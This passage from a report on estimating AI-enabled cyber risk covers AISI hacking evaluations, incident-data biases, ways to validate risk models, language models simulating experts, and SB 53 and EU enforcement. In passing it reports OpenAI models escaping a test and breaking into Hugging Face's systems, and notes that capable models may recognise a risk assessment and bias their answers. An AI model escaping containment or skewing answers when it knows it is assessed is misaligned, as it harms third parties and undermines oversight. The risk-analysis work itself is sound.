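In another series of tests, the limits AISI sets make models look weaker. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates the length of hacking task that a model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long an expert would need. AISI gives each model a simple scaffold and only 2.5 million tokens per task. Without the token cap, success rates are too high for AISI to calculate a length. Only six tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with the cap.

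In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of tasks AI models can complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, it would grow by about 30% in eight weeks, the time SaferAI's consultation of human experts took.

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) measures how AI defenders affect the success of AI attackers in simulated networks. Without defenders, the attackers succeeded between 41% and 100% of the time, depending on the scenario. The paper then adds AI agents that watch for intruders and strengthen the network during the attack, and compares the attackers' results. Such comparisons could help estimate a factor that SaferAI's models hold fixed, although AI defenders in a simulation may react faster or slower than a real company.

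Greater realism can also make tests dangerous. AISI gave models internet access because real attackers have it, and that access led to the harmful runs described earlier. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened internet access and began monitoring runs live. These precautions are sensible, but they may make the tests less like real attacks.

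### What incident records leave out

Incident records describe real attacks, but victims notice and report successes far more often than failures. Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts and 60 succeed. If victims report half of the successes but only 2% of the failures, the records will contain 30 successes and about 19 failures. An analyst who divided the recorded successes by all recorded attempts would estimate a success rate of 61%, when the true rate is 6%.

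The same bias can hide uplift. If AI raises the true success rate by half, from 6% to 9%, the rate in the records rises by only about a sixth, from 61% to 71%. An analyst would do better to compare the number of reported successes, which also rises by half if victims' reporting habits and the number of attempts stay the same.

Records also rarely show whether the attacker used AI. Jackson and colleagues note that databases of software flaws usually do not record AI's role, even when other sources confirm it. Developers can see AI's role in their own account data, but only for the misuse they detect. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* worried that developers publicise their successes more than their failures.

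The law does not yet fill these gaps. In July, OpenAI's models escaped a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, did not cover the incident, as Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI, which had opposed the law, asked the state in August to strengthen it.

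The baseline without AI is becoming harder to observe. Suppose gangs succeed 6% of the time without AI and 9% with it, and half of them already use it. The average success rate in recent records would be 7.5%. An analyst who took that as the baseline would conclude that AI multiplies success by 1.2, when the true figure is 1.5.

Jackson and colleagues expect that researchers may eventually be able to measure uplift only by recruiting people and giving AI to some of them. But people who learned to program with AI may do worse without it than hackers did in 2021, so such a trial could measure their dependence on AI as well as the new ability it gives them.

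### Testing the estimates

Jackson and colleagues note that nobody can show a risk model is accurate without comparing it with real outcomes, but the model's purpose is to help people avoid those outcomes. The available tests can therefore only partly show whether a model is accurate.

Comparing estimates with past incidents works best for common crimes. SaferAI compared its ransom figures with a published total, and the worm estimates can be compared with two major attacks since 2009. For catastrophes, past incidents mainly help set an upper limit on the risk. Murray and colleagues point out that the lack of biological attacks in recent years limits how high the risk can be, but this limit is loose. If 20 years pass without an event and the risk is the same each year, the yearly probability could still be as high as 14% at 95% confidence. Ruling out a yearly probability of 1.5% at the same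 confidence would take about 200 years without an event.

Researchers have made more progress by testing one component at a time. The novice laboratory trial tested a single factor in biological risk, and the forecasts for it were too high. With such trials, researchers can correct an input within months, without waiting for an attack. But a model with accurate components can still give the wrong total if it leaves out the links between them, as in the example of the office assistant's filter.

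Sensitivity analysis changes one input at a time to see how much the result moves. The table does this for SaferAI's baseline estimate of ransomware against small companies, varying each input across SaferAI's range for it and keeping the others at their best guesses.

| Factor | Range | Yearly loss |
|---|---|---|
| Number of gangs | 1 to 40 | $10 million to $416 million |
| Attempts per gang | 75 to 500 | $39 million to $260 million |
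| Initial access | 25% to 90% | $43 million to $156 million |
| Command and control | 80% to 100% | $92 million to $116 million |

Better data on the number of gangs would improve this total far more than another test of whether gangs can stay in contact with their malware. Murray and colleagues expect the same pattern elsewhere, because quantities, unlike probabilities, have no upper limit. Research on the number of gangs would improve the estimate of uplift less, because an error in the baseline number mostly cancels out of that estimate.

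A sensitivity analysis can show which errors would matter but not whether anyone has made them. Jackson and colleagues also suggest checking whether factors keep the same order of importance when different experts supply the answers. SaferAI's models would not always pass this check, because their ranking of two attack steps depended on whether the analyst used best guesses or averages.

Analysts can also build several models of the same risk and compare them. Weather forecasters combine models by giving more weight to those that have predicted well, but no AI risk model has a long enough record to be weighted this way. Jackson and colleagues compare the assumptions behind SaferAI's method and the Berkeley network without running either. SaferAI and the Berkeley group have both modelled phishing, so someone could run their models on the same scenario and see where the results differ.

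Scoring forecasts is the most direct test. A common measure, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. The worm estimates would score as follows for a single year.

| Yearly chance of a major worm | Score if none occurs | Score if one occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Halstead and Righetti: 4.2% | 0.002 | 0.918 |
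| Superforecasters: 26% | 0.068 | 0.548 |
| Experts: 38% | 0.144 | 0.384 |

One year of data could not show which of the three estimates is best, because under all of them a year without an event is more likely than a year with one. Estimates can be scored sooner if they concern frequent events, such as reported ransomware attacks, or the results of trials. Forecasters have already been tested this way on the laboratory trial and on the dates by which AI would reach certain abilities. ForecastBench, a project that compares the forecasts of people and AI systems, could include more such questions, but Jackson and colleagues note that it does not yet cover the technical questions that matter most for AI risk.

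### Using a language model to estimate AI risk

Before using a language model to simulate experts, SaferAI tested whether the model's answers made sense. The model could distinguish harder hacking puzzles from easier ones. It estimated more uplift from AI that could solve harder tasks, and its estimates moved in the right direction when the team changed the attackers' skill or the victims' defences. Its answers followed a similar pattern to those of one of two groups of human experts. When the team described the same AI system by its scores on two different benchmarks, the model's uplift estimates differed by at most 3.6 percentage points.

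These tests check consistency more than accuracy. A thermometer that always reads ten degrees too high could pass them, because it still rises on warm days and gives nearly the same reading twice. SaferAI's comparison with nine human experts is a stronger test of accuracy, but those experts may be wrong too.

Estimating the risk with a language model is also circular, because the model has much in common with the AI systems under assessment. It was probably trained on many of the same security reports that analysts used to set the baseline, so its agreement with them is not independent confirmation. If language models in general misjudge how useful they are to criminals, simulating more experts with the same model would repeat the error and make it look like a consensus. Jackson and colleagues add that more capable models may recognise that they are being used in a risk assessment, which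 could bias their answers.

Human experts also share sources and blind spots, and nobody has shown that they estimate these risks more accurately. The best way to address circularity is therefore to test experts and models on outcomes that neither could have known, such as the results of unpublished trials. Using models from several developers would also help, but the benefit is limited because they learn from much of the same text. Jackson and colleagues cite research by Selby and colleagues in which different models gave inconsistent estimates and favoured situations common in their training data. This bias is a particular weakness in estimates about a kind of attack that has never happened.

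A regulator might not accept a language model's estimates, even if they are accurate. Officials may trust a panel of people more, and if an estimate would restrict a company's product, the company could easily object that a rival's model produced it. Jackson and colleagues favour combining language models with human oversight.

### How good an estimate needs to be

How accurate an estimate must be depends on the decision it informs. In the office assistant example, the expected loss was $20,000 a year, which a better filter would have cut to $10,000 and tighter permissions to $4,000. If the company actually receives ten times as many hostile emails as the analyst thought, all three figures should be ten times higher, but tighter permissions are still the better choice.

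The same error would be serious if the company had set a limit of $50,000 a year, because the estimate of $20,000 is below the limit while the true loss of $200,000 is four times the limit. The company would also need the absolute figures to decide whether either safeguard was worth its price.

Rankings can still be wrong if the error is in the estimated effect of a safeguard. The $4,000 loss assumes that tighter permissions leave the harmful act possible in 10% of cases. If the real figure were 30%, the loss would be $12,000 and the filter would be better. An analyst who only wants to rank safeguards should therefore put most effort into measuring each one's effect, and can accept a rough count of attackers.

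Enforcing a limit also requires the analyst to account for scenarios the model leaves out. If a model puts the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 0.5% but its scenarios represent only 30% of the total risk, the real chance is about 1.7%. Jackson and colleagues suggest that many current methods give a lower bound for this reason. Murray and colleagues propose that analysts work out how each modelled scenario relates to the wider class it represents, and scale the limit to match. This is the hardest part, because nobody knows what share of the total risk the missing scenarios make up. SaferAI's selection also favours attacks that have happened before, which Murray and colleagues defend as reasonable for a forecast of the next 12 months.

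### What laws and companies ask for

SB 53 requires frontier developers to assess catastrophic risks and publish their assessments. Its definition of such a risk specifies the size of the harm, but no probability above which the risk becomes unacceptable. The law is in force, but California is still working out how to apply it. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) list open questions such as which companies it should cover, how detailed their safety frameworks must be, and how officials should sort incident reports. They think the law's main purpose is to produce evidence for later policy by having companies describe their own practices and the government check the claims. New York and Illinois have passed related laws, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

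The European Union asks more directly for risk modelling. Measure 3.3 of its Code of Practice calls on providers of the most advanced models to use "state of the art" methods. Jackson and colleagues point out that the Code does not define the phrase and that experts disagree about its meaning. A provider that offers only a qualitative scenario could therefore satisfy one reading of the measure but fail another that requires a full numerical model.

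The European Commission's enforcement powers over AI models took effect on 2 August 2026. The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their sale and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its AI Office sent providers the first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The Commission has also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The companies' answers could provide some of the incident data that these analyses lack, if the Commission shares them.

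Companies mostly still rely on capability thresholds. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that risk thresholds measure the danger more directly, but considers them hard to apply reliably because estimates of future risk are so uncertain. Several capability thresholds are themselves ambiguous because they depend on words such as "significant" or "meaningful". In the version of OpenAI's framework that the Forum reproduces, a model reaches the "High" level if it can automate complete attacks on "reasonably hardened targets". The Zero Energy result is strong evidence of that ability, although it is debatable whether a network that no security team monitors counts as hardened.

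Whether an estimate is good enough depends on how it will be used. The small trial in Reflection AI's November 2026 report on its open model Beam can help rank Beam against a rival open model, but it could not show that either model stays below a legal limit.

### Who should build and check the models

The workshop brought together 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance, and the paper by Jackson and colleagues followed in September 2026. Participants broadly agreed on designing benchmarks for particular scenarios. They did not agree on how often to update a risk model, but most wanted a new attack campaign or a much more capable AI system to trigger a review, without waiting for a fixed date. The paper does not settle which kind of diagram suits which risk, how much detail the data can support or what counts as adequate validation. Its authors include developers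 of three of the methods discussed, so they have an interest in the field's growth, though they are frank about its weaknesses.

Some participants wanted AI developers to build at least a baseline version of the models, because developers know their systems best and should bear the cost. Outside evaluators would then challenge that version with their own information. But a developer might choose favourable assumptions, and an evaluator who saw only the final number could not find them. Jackson and colleagues therefore recommend that companies disclose their assumptions and evidence, with the most sensitive details going only to trusted technical bodies.

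They also argue that an organisation should not audit a developer it has previously provided services to. Inside the company, the EU Code already calls for providers to assign four responsibilities for risk: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. DG CNECT's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), from the Commission's digital policy department, offers a checklist for dividing them. This division can keep the team that wants to release a model from being its only assessor, but everyone involved still works for the same company.

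Participants pointed to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System as a model for getting better incident data. It lets the airline industry share safety problems without reporting them directly to the regulator. An AI version would need legal protection for companies that report a danger before they have fixed it, because they otherwise have good reason to stay silent.

Participants also discussed a body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change that would compare independently built models and publish an overall judgement. The climate panel works by consensus, however, and Jackson and colleagues note that this has exposed it to pressure from governments that prefer low estimates. AI developers and the countries that host them would have similar reasons to push estimates down.
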